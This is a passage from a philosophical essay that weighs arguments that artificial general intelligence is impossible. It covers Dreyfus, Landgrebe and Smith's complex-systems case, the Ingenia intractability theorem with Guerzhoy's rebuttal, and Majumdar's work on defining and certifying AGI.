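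Dreyfus looked for an alternative to rules. He thought that Rodney Brooks's robots, which worked without a central store of sentences, avoided the frame problem without solving it, because they responded "only to fixed isolable features of the environment". He preferred Walter Freeman's theory of the brain, in which past experience shapes stable patterns of activity that sort the possible responses to a situation. A trained network is closer to this than to a rulebook, since its abilities also came from examples and nobody wrote them down. Learning therefore answers Dreyfus's objection to explicit rules, but not his claim that intelligence needs a body and a life among other people.

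Ragnar Fjelland revived that claim in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020). He considered the objection that deep learning had made Dreyfus obsolete, and answered that computers are still not "in the world". But it is unclear what this would prevent computers from doing. Text and video record much of what people have learned by having bodies, and robots do act in the world. If some task requires having had a childhood, Fjelland's supporters should be able to name it.

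*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* describes a failure in August 2025, when Google's Gemini got stuck in loops on problems it couldn't solve and produced expressions of frustration. The essay attributes this to a lack of subjective awareness, which it says Gemini needed to recognise and report its own ignorance. But a program can report that it has failed without having experiences, as a calculator does when it displays an error. The essay also cites Gemini as the source for its account, which is odd if Gemini has no knowledge of its own states.

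### Guesses, and uses that nobody has listed

Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that common sense depends on abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which means guessing at a cause that would account for what you see. If your car won't start, for example, you might guess that the battery is dead. Deduction works out what must follow from what you already accept, and induction generalises from examples. Larson argued that neither the deduction of older AI nor the induction of machine learning amounts to abduction, and that nobody knows how to program it. This is a method claim, since he left open whether somebody might find out how. Fodor had a related worry that computation works only on local information, whereas the best explanation of something may depend on anything a person knows.

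Larson's point describes how networks learn better than it describes what they can do afterwards. Training on text is induction, but the text is full of people explaining things, and a network has to approximate the doctor's guess to predict the next words of a diagnosis. Whether it can also explain something unlike anything in its training data has to be tested by experiment and can't be settled by calling the training "induction".

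Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, think that even abduction is not enough. A mechanic who diagnoses a dead battery already has a list of parts and what they do, whereas someone who wants to fry eggs on the hot engine has to divide the car up differently. Their argument runs as follows:

1. General intelligence includes the ability to improvise, which means finding new uses for things to suit one's goals.
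2. Nobody can list all these uses in advance. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint or wedge a door. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, a tractor chassis or something to crack coconuts on, and you cannot deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm works with a fixed set of categories and can only recombine them.
4. An algorithm therefore cannot discover a truly new use, so AGI is impossible on any computer equivalent to a Turing machine.

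Unlike Fjelland, they don't think putting the computer in the world would help. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block has hard, sharp corners, but it might equally discover that the block can slide to the left. It has no way to tell which discovery is useful, and no score goes up as it gets closer to a solution, so it can succeed only by luck.

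The second step seems right, but the third does not support the conclusion. An alphabet is fixed, yet nobody has a list of all the books that people could write with it. An LLM's tokens are fixed too, and any use that a person could describe in words is some sequence of tokens, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The model might still fail to find the useful sequences. But a system that has learned a lot about hard, heavy and brittle things does not search at random, as the coconut robot does. If it can use tools or act, it can also test its guesses. An LLM that suggested cracking a coconut on an engine block would prove little, because that example has been in print since 2022. A fair test would need objects and problems that nobody has written about.

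Roli and colleagues answer the objection from deep learning by arguing that designers still choose the variables and the function that the network maximises, which implicitly fixes the categories. But an engineer who trains a network to predict the next token does not thereby decide what it can say about engine blocks. Roli and colleagues also compare their result to Gödel's and note that, in practice, relevant statements about numbers that the theory cannot prove or disprove are exceedingly rare. If the analogy holds, improvisations that no algorithm can produce might also be rare, and a machine could match most people without them.

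The objection they take most seriously is that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by its behaviour, in which case their argument "may be of no practical importance". They answer that organisms maintain and repair themselves, and that their account of agency explains more than an algorithmic one. This may be a good reason to think organisms differ from computers, but it does not identify a task that computers will fail at, so what began as an argument about capability ends up much closer to Searle's.

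### Relevance and goals

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument from new uses to relevance in general. Algorithms operate in a "small world", where every problem is already defined, while organisms live in a "large world", where clues are scarce and ambiguous and what matters depends on the creature. To a paramecium, water is like syrup that it has to drill through, while a porpoise hardly notices the viscosity and needs a streamlined body. An organism has to turn its situation into a definite problem before it can reason about it, and Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully capture how it does this. Rules of thumb don't help, because the organism must already know which features are relevant to know which rule applies. An algorithm that searched for the relevant features would need some way to limit its search, which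 again requires judging what is relevant.

This argument repeats Dreyfus's regress, but Jaeger and colleagues also apply it to learning systems. They say the programmer indirectly supplies the frame even in unsupervised learning, where nobody labels the examples. But the regress is a problem only for a system that has to infer what is relevant before it can respond to anything. Organisms avoid it because evolution and experience have already shaped what they respond to, and training might do the same for a network.

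Jaeger and colleagues think the difference lies in goals. They argue that things can be good or bad for an organism because it has to keep itself alive, while nothing is good or bad for an algorithm. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger similarly argues that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. He has not changed his mind since. Brain Inspired's podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (July 2026) presents the ability to judge which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

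Roli and colleagues claimed that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so that no action comes from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the forum thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replied that an LLM has plenty of such history in its trained weights, and a short-term version in the text it is currently processing. This answers the claim about history, but it doesn't show that the system has anything at stake.

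Whether AGI needs goals of its own depends partly on the definition. Roli and colleagues' definition includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals", but the ten abilities used by Hendrycks and colleagues do not. Even a system that gets its overall aim from people has to decide which smaller problems are worth solving. An AI agent asked to cut a factory's energy bill, for example, has to decide whether to start with the boilers or the night shift. If such agents kept choosing badly however much they learned, that would be evidence that Jaeger and colleagues had found a limit on what machines can do. If they choose well, they may still have no stake in the result, but that would not limit their performance, just as a lack of understanding does not limit the Chinese Room's.

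## Is the human mind too complex a system to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think Dreyfus was right about AI but gave the wrong kind of reasons. Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, draws on the mathematics of complex systems, whereas Dreyfus drew on Heidegger. According to *In Our Own Image* (2024), the book came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT.

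In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith conclude that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, as is a program that solves the halting problem. They distinguish this from things that are impossible with today's technology and things that would break the laws of physics. They also say that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow.

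### The argument

Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
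6. Nobody can therefore emulate them, so AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who accept that complex systems obey the laws of physics, and their argument doesn't require a soul or undiscovered physics. Unlike Searle, they are talking about what machines can do. Faster chips would not help, because a computer can only run a model that a person or a training algorithm has already produced.

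Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. In a review of their book, the philosopher Simon (2023) gives the weather and the stock market as examples of complex systems and goes through the seven features that they list. The parts of a complex system come and go, and different kinds of part interact in different ways. Several physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. The seventh feature, non-ergodicity, needs more explanation.

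Rapaport (2024) objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that the book almost defines a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. The fourth premise would then be true by definition, and the fifth would need separate proof that the brain is such a system. Simon is not sure that the brain has all seven features, since researchers disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is.

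### A bet with good odds that ruins most players

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make non-ergodicity the formal core of their case. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if the average over one very long run equals the average over all possible runs. Dice are a simple example. One person who rolls a die for years and a million people who roll once each will both average about 3.5. In symbols, if X(t) is the quantity at time *t* and E[X] is its average over all possible runs, then

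(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞.

The process is non-ergodic if the left-hand side never settles or settles on a value other than E[X]. Observations of a single run then depend on how the run began and what has happened in it since.

Landgrebe and Smith take their example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, the toss of a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss, in either order, turn £100 into £90. Anyone who plays for long enough will have about as many wins as losses, so their wealth falls by about 5% a round (√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds, players who started with £100 have about £13,000 on average, but a player with exactly 50 wins has 52p. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few extremely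 lucky ones account for the high average.

The gamble is a good warning against trusting averages, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model, since a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. But then the obstacle to modelling is the lack of patterns, and non-ergodicity is a poor guide to that, since the gamble is non-ergodic in wealth even though its odds are the same in every round.

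### From the bet to machine learning

Developers can measure a learning system's average error on the examples they have, but they want to know its expected error on the cases it will handle in use. According to statistical theory, if the examples and those later cases all come from one fixed distribution, a low average error on enough examples makes a low expected error likely under suitable conditions.

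Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails for human intelligence. Because people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, the data a system receives in use will differ from its training data, so excellent results in training don't guarantee good results later. They infer that nobody can adequately sample the behaviour human intelligence generates.

A system can be non-ergodic even if its rules never change. A program could estimate the odds in Peters's gamble from a thousand rounds, and the estimate would still be good for the next thousand, even though wealth in the game is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith must also show that the rules people live by keep changing in ways that can't be predicted from the past. Some things do change like that, but much of what people know, such as arithmetic or the fact that dropped cups fall, does not.

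When the data change, the theory no longer guarantees that a learning system will do well, but that doesn't mean the system will do badly. Its performance depends on how the new cases differ from the old ones and on what it has learned. Landgrebe and Smith state their condition as a formula that holds whenever the new data add anything to the old. If a program has learned addition from a million sums, the first sum it hasn't seen meets this condition, but the program may still get it right.

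### Can a big enough network represent anything?

Defenders of neural networks often cite a theorem that George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error, some network with a single layer of units between its inputs and outputs stays within that margin of the function over the whole region. Each unit can apply almost any function that is not a polynomial. Defenders argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a big enough network can represent it.

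Landgrebe and Smith give three answers in their 2026 paper:

- The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, not that training on a finite set of examples will find them.
- It covers fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas in nature the range of possible inputs is open and shifting.
- It takes for granted that there is a stable function to approximate, which they think non-ergodicity puts in doubt.

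The first answer is correct, and it is enough to show that the theorem does not imply AGI. The third is weaker because, although people do respond differently to the same words on different days, the function can take their history as part of its input. In an earlier paper about conversation, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) emphasized that dialogue lacks the Markov property, meaning that what comes next depends on more than the immediately preceding state. For example, someone may go back to a remark from half an hour ago. An LLM doesn't need the Markov property, because its input is the whole conversation so far, up to some maximum length.

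### Can a computer simulate any physical system?

The other theoretical reply to Landgrebe and Smith starts from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, a much stronger claim than the Church–Turing thesis. He showed that an ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can. The brain is a finite physical system, so if Deutsch is right, a universal quantum computer could simulate it.

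Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, which is fair. They also point out that to simulate a brain, programmers would need its Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for its energy that determines how it changes, and the exact initial state of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. Programmers would need the same for the brain's surroundings, because the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with them. Nobody has this data or any way to measure it.

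That is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle. But Landgrebe and Smith say they claim only that nobody can obtain models of a complex system's dynamics, not that the dynamics would be uncomputable if known. They call this "in-practice unobtainability". The halting problem is different, because no program could solve it even if we knew everything about the machines in question. Their claim therefore belongs with the practical impossibility claims, although they write of mathematical impossibility in the book.

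Their last answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one run of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. This is true but irrelevant. An exact simulation of an economist could no more forecast the next crash than the economist could, but a machine that did everything an economist can do would be well on the way to AGI.

### Where is the proof?

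Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, points out that "cannot" in the fourth premise might mean that no *known* mathematical method can model complex systems, or that there *could not be* such a method. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but support only the first. For much of the book, they examine existing approaches one by one and argue that each must fail, using phrases like "any known type of mathematical model". To prove that no program solves the halting problem, mathematicians suppose that one does and derive a contradiction. The book contains no comparable proof about complex systems.

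Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They concede that new mathematics might in theory change this, but argue that it would have to be a bigger advance than the calculus, and that eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022) that "we are not holding our breath". Rapaport calls citing the physicists an appeal to authority, and remarks that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus either. The comparison doesn't really work, because perpetual motion would violate well-established laws of physics, while no known law rules out a new kind of mathematics.

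Rapaport also complains that Landgrebe and Smith demand too much. They want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are nowhere near that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. Every model leaves things out, including the ones in people's heads, and Rapaport thinks these omissions make action possible, since anyone who tried to take account of everything would never act.

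Landgrebe and Smith can answer that their book doesn't ask for perfect models, only for ones that are "synoptic and adequate", which Simon takes to mean accurate enough for the task at hand. But that standard varies with the task, and the way to find out whether a model meets it is to try the model. Simon mentions NASA's recent successes with spacecraft. Even the motion of three bodies under gravity has no general exact solution, but engineers found approximations good enough to fly the missions.

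In 2024 Rapaport thought that LLMs only appeared to understand language, and that AGI would need other techniques as well. He compares the book's argument to claiming that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

### Does a machine have to copy the brain?

The second premise, that the only way to AGI is to emulate the brain, seems the weakest of the five. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, or doing things the way it does, from simulating it, which he uses to mean getting the same results by any method. AGI requires only the same results, and only for the range of tasks people can do. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

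Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2026 that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working, because even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs the brain. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but it doesn't show that anything with the same abilities needs them, just as a petrol car's need for petrol doesn't show that every car needs it.

Simon also distinguishes between copying a particular thing and making another thing of the same kind. Nobody can predict to the minute when a hurricane now out at sea will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Someone who wanted to upload their own mind might need a model of that particular mind, but an AGI need not be a copy of anyone.

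The word "model" also has two meanings in the argument. The third premise is about a model that predicts what a brain will do. But when Landgrebe and Smith say that computers run only models, they include LLMs, which are trained on text and don't predict brain activity. Engineers don't need the first kind of model to build the second.

### Would the argument also stop brains from learning?

People learn from a limited past and must act in a future that differs from it. If changing data made learning impossible for every system, people couldn't learn either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence.

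But people do come prepared. In their 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that using language well means drawing on past experiences that have become engrained in the nervous system, and they credit evolution with the ability to use language. They therefore face the same question as Jaeger and colleagues, which is why training could not do for a network what evolution and experience have done for the brain. Saying that the brain is a complex system doesn't answer it, since they have not shown which of the brain's complexities make language use possible.

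Simon makes a related point about the claim that people cope with complex surroundings. If coping with a hurricane means getting by with rough forecasts, then rough models are enough, and computers already supply some of the best ones. If coping requires more than that, then people don't cope, and an AGI wouldn't have to either.

He also questions the claim that digital systems lack complexity. A network's weights change during training, and their final values can depend on their initial ones, which is non-ergodic behaviour. This makes it harder to argue that computers are the wrong kind of system, though it doesn't make the network intelligent.

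### The claim about conversation

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith applied their reasoning to human dialogue, where it is easier to check. They argued that AGI is impossible because it requires mastering dialogue in its full generality, which no machine could do. They named three "insurmountable hurdles": dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, it varies so much that nobody could collect enough training data, and much of what speakers mean is not in their words.

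One of their examples is the sentence "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall." Two British tourists in France who say this may be worrying about when the war memorials on the Somme close. Two truck drivers from Oklahoma may be worrying about traffic between Paris, Texas, and Abbeville, Louisiana. A listener has to know who is speaking to know which places they mean.

In the paper, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that most people would quickly sense that a machine was not a normal conversation partner. They also predicted that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, could not produce convincing dialogue, because conversation has no winner and so nothing to score. They noted that GPT-2, an early LLM, had answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test correctly.

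The first prediction has failed, at least for short conversations by text. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a test in which people chatted for five minutes with either a person or a machine. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a harder test, in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to say which was which. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person.

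The prediction about rewards has also held up poorly. Developers now routinely train LLMs on human judges' preferences between answers, which provide a score even though a conversation has no winner.

Five minutes is not long, though, and in the 2024 experiment judges relied more on style and social cues than on signs of intelligence in the traditional sense. Landgrebe and Smith had also said beforehand that passing Turing's original test was not a useful criterion for AGI. So these results refute their forecast about what people would notice, but not their claim about dialogue in general. Testing that claim would require long conversations in which misunderstandings accumulate and each speaker's aims change.

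According to the publisher's description, Landgrebe and Smith keep their core argument in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) and now apply it to ChatGPT as well. In 2026 they described LLMs as partial models of a complex system, good at producing mostly correct syntax, and still held that such models cannot emulate the changing contexts and intentions of a dialogue. They dismissed high benchmark scores as largely a product of leaked test questions and of developers training for the test.

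Landgrebe and Smith also make a new prediction, that tests which keep using fresh material will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false, because the judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments typed their own messages, and few of those can have appeared word for word in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean sequences that differ from the training material in some deeper way. To make the prediction testable, they would have to say how different a sequence must be for a machine's success with it to count against their claim.

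## Is learning human-level intelligence from data provably intractable?

Rapaport complained that Landgrebe and Smith never derive a contradiction from the assumption that someone has succeeded. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to derive one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some program could think as people do. But they claim that finding such a program by machine learning would take more time than anyone will ever have.

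### What "intractable" means

Suppose you are drawing up a guest list under conditions such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "if Carol comes, Dave stays at home". Each guest is either in or out, so *n* guests allow 2ⁿ possible lists. Three guests allow 8 lists, 30 allow about a billion, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It may take a long time to find a list that meets all the conditions, even though you can check any one list quickly.

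Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of tractable problems, and NP is the class of problems for which some method can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives sudoku as an example of an NP problem that seems hard to solve without trying many possibilities. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, including breaking today's best encryption. Most computer scientists believe, but nobody has proved, that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-hard problem is tractable.

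NP-hardness is a property of a whole class of cases. The guest-list problem is NP-hard if a condition can involve three guests. If every condition involves at most two, as in the examples above, a fast method works for any number of guests. You can't tell whether a particular list is hard without looking at its conditions.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They make the job as easy as they can:

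- Ingenia can keep drawing examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias.
- Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that does the job is sure to exist.
- The method may fail most of the time, and the program it finds only has to do slightly better than chance.

To make this precise, they code each situation *s* as a string of *n* binary digits. D is the distribution that the examples come from, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most a given size K whose output A(s) satisfies

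Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

for situations drawn from D. The method has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n). The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance level. If there are four possible behaviours and a person would show only one of them, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, but for large *n* they must stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed *d*. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, a program that is human-like in 25.01% of situations would be good enough.

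The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw pairs (x, y), where *x* is a string of *n* binary digits and *y* is 0 or 1, and you know that one of two things is true:

- Some fast program of size at most *k* always predicts *y* correctly from *x*.
- No program of that size, fast or slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

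You have to say which. For *n* = 10,000 and *c* = 1/2, the best program in the second case beats a coin toss by at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the two cases could hardly be further apart. Yet Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues use his result as follows:

1. Suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its pairs to M, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour.
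3. Test the program that M returns on fresh pairs. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This solves Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time with high probability, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So M does not exist.

They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They extend this to single capacities such as language or reasoning. They also argue that building these capacities separately would not help, because anyone who could then combine them would have solved the intractable problem. In the Dutch-language magazine Computable, van Rooij calls creating AGI "impossible", which is a stronger claim than the paper's, that it is possible in principle but infeasible.

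The paper also says that AI systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much they improve, but a system can be wrong in that many situations and still have a low error rate. If 100 binary digits describe a situation, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, so a system that failed in one case in a million would still be wrong in about 10²⁴ of them. The paper's more serious claim, that the share of errors can't be kept small either, depends on the theorem.

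### Bright and dark images

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in the second step. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (a 2024 preprint, published in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026), he points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof uses D for any distribution from which a fast program can draw samples.

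This matters because the same proof would show that no feasible method can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, and an image is dark if its average is below 128. The situations are now images, coded in binary, and the behaviours are the labels "bright" and "dark", so the chance level is 1/2. If a feasible method M could learn from labelled images to do better than chance, we could solve Perfect-vs-Chance by giving M the pairs, testing the programs it returns and answering according to the results. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, M can't exist.

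But this is easy to learn. A program can average the pixels in each example, try every whole-number cut-off from 0 to 255 and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes. For an image with a million pixels, that takes about a million additions and a few hundred comparisons.

The proof goes wrong when it gives M the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance. M only had to learn about brightness, so for other pairs it may return a useless program even when a perfect program exists, and its failure doesn't show whether one does. Likewise, a method that could learn human behaviour might be useless on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance.

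Guerzhoy makes the same point with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would also imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012.

If Ingenia's method must work for every distribution that a fast program can sample from, the theorem holds, given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. But it is then about learning any easily computed function from examples, and researchers have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some such functions can't be learned. If the method only has to learn human behaviour, the theorem remains unproved. The ideal conditions don't help, because van Rooij and colleagues also made Ingenia's job much harder by requiring a method that works for every distribution.

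Guerzhoy compares this to calling one particular guest list hard because guest lists are hard in general, though he uses a standard logic problem with the same structure. People often do well in practice on problems that are NP-hard in general. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) credits AI and other advances in computing with most of the good consequences that P = NP would have, while codes remain unbroken. Codes are a special case because their designers deliberately choose hard instances.

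Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. He doesn't claim that machines can learn human-level intelligence, or that anyone can repair their proof.

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In a 2026 article warning psychologists about AI hype, van Rooij still treats the theorem as established. According to Guerzhoy, she has also implied that it matters that D is restricted to distributions that a fast program can sample from. But bright and dark images meet that condition too, as do many distributions that have nothing to do with people.

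### Could part of human behaviour be unlearnable?

A defender of the theorem might look for some human behaviour as hard to learn as Perfect-vs-Chance. People can follow almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, including a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Perhaps no machine could learn such a function from inputs and outputs alone.

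Guerzhoy gives two answers. The first is that people who carry out long calculations write down the steps, and a learner that saw those steps would have a much easier task. If the examples leave the steps out, the task may become impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, neither machines nor other people can learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, so a machine's failure to do so isn't a defect. The second answer is that people mostly follow algorithms that somebody has already written down. If the training data includes the code for a hash function, a machine doesn't have to rediscover the function from examples.

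The theorem is also about imitating people, which is not the same as AGI. In AI-by-Learning, a program succeeds only if it does something that a person might do. By this standard, a chess program that beats everyone fails whenever it makes a strong move that no person would consider. Even a correct proof that machines can't imitate people would leave open whether they can match people's results in other ways.

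### No free lunch, and why learning works anyway

Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Every learning method makes assumptions, and it could not learn anything without them.

There are eight strings of three binary digits. If a learner knows whether an unknown function gives 0 or 1 for seven of them, two functions still fit the data, one giving 0 for the eighth string and the other giving 1. If all functions are equally likely, any guess about the eighth value is right half the time. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this by showing that, averaged over all possible functions, no learner does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen.

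Almost all of those functions have no pattern to learn. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that assign 0 or 1 to each. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of up to 100 binary digits, so hardly any functions have a description that short. The functions people care about are very unusual because they do have patterns. For example, human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike.

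A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of the functions that fit its examples over others. Convolutional networks, the first networks to do well on ImageNet, apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, so a network that has learned to recognise an ear in one corner can recognise one in another. This bias suits photographs but would be useless on data where the meaning of a pattern depends entirely on its position.

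Data can have a pattern and still be hard to learn from. In the first case of Perfect-vs-Chance, a short, fast program is always right, but it is hard to find. A useful bias must therefore also make the search quick. Guerzhoy admits that nobody may ever find such a bias for AGI, but nobody has proved that it can't exist.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. If doing so is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely has happened here. This counts against the view that no feasible process could produce a human-level mind. It is less effective against the Ingenia theorem, which concerns learning from samples of human behaviour, because evolution did not learn from such samples. Children are a closer comparison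 because they learn language from other people's behaviour, using brains that evolution has already biased towards it.

### Is AGI undefined, or impossible to certify?

Other recent impossibility arguments depend on what AGI means. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the term has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how likely each is to come up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. Without these, he says, claims about AGI are undefined rather than false. He considers "human-level" too vague a substitute, because people differ greatly and are good only at the kinds of task they are used to.

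This demand is useful, and it applies equally to people who announce that AGI is near without saying what they mean. But it doesn't make AGI impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the abilities, the weights and the standard of comparison. Their choices are debatable, but they largely meet the demand.

Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. Suppose a system must succeed at 95% of tasks to count as AGI, and it succeeds at 97%. Moving one percentage point of probability from some tasks to others can't lower its success rate below 96%. But if every task changes slightly, perhaps through a rewording, the system could in theory fail them all. Tests can show whether a particular system is that fragile.

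His last result is that no algorithm can reliably certify AGI, including one that the AI runs on itself. It draws on Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For any program P, one can build another that first runs P and then, if P halts, behaves like an AGI. A perfect AGI detector applied to this second program would reveal whether P halts, so it would solve the halting problem.

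Like Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, this limits what can be guaranteed about a system more than what the system can do. A strict time limit weakens the obstacle, because an examiner with a finite list of tasks could in principle run them all and count the failures. For a longer list, a random sample of tasks would give good evidence, though not proof, as it does when we test people.

The "infinite choice barrier", a self-published argument from 2025, overlooks this difference between having an ability and certifying it. It claims that any computable method of making decisions over a suitably infinite range of problems will make arbitrarily large errors on some of them. Its proof sketch relies on Rice's theorem, but the fact that no algorithm can check whether a program always decides well doesn't imply that every program sometimes decides badly. Even if every program did, failing at one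 problem out of infinitely many would not put a machine below the human level, since people fail at some problems too.

Another claim in the argument is that an AI with a fixed set of symbols could never invent a new concept, such as Einstein's relative time. But Einstein explained relative time in existing words and mathematical symbols. Roli and colleagues' argument about fixed categories had the same weakness. A further claim is that learning fails where extreme events are so large that the average is infinite. Some averages do become useless there, but a program can still estimate the median, or how often losses exceed a million pounds.

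### What a sound proof would need

A proof that machines can't learn human-level intelligence from data would have to start with the definitions that Majumdar asks for. It would also have to describe the distribution of situations and behaviour mathematically, because a proof can't use facts about human behaviour that it never states. Guerzhoy regards this requirement as a fundamental barrier. The relevant cognitive science is not yet developed enough to supply such a description.

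The proof would then have to show that this particular distribution is hard for every feasible learner, including one whose inductive bias suits it. The hard situations would have to be common or important, and ones that people can handle, since AGI doesn't require a machine to do what no person can.

The problem would also have to be hard at realistic sizes. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as *n* increases without limit. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps is still practical when *n* is 20, because that is only about a million steps. People have limited memories and short lives, so the proof would need specific numbers for the situations they deal with.

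## Can a machine originate anything?

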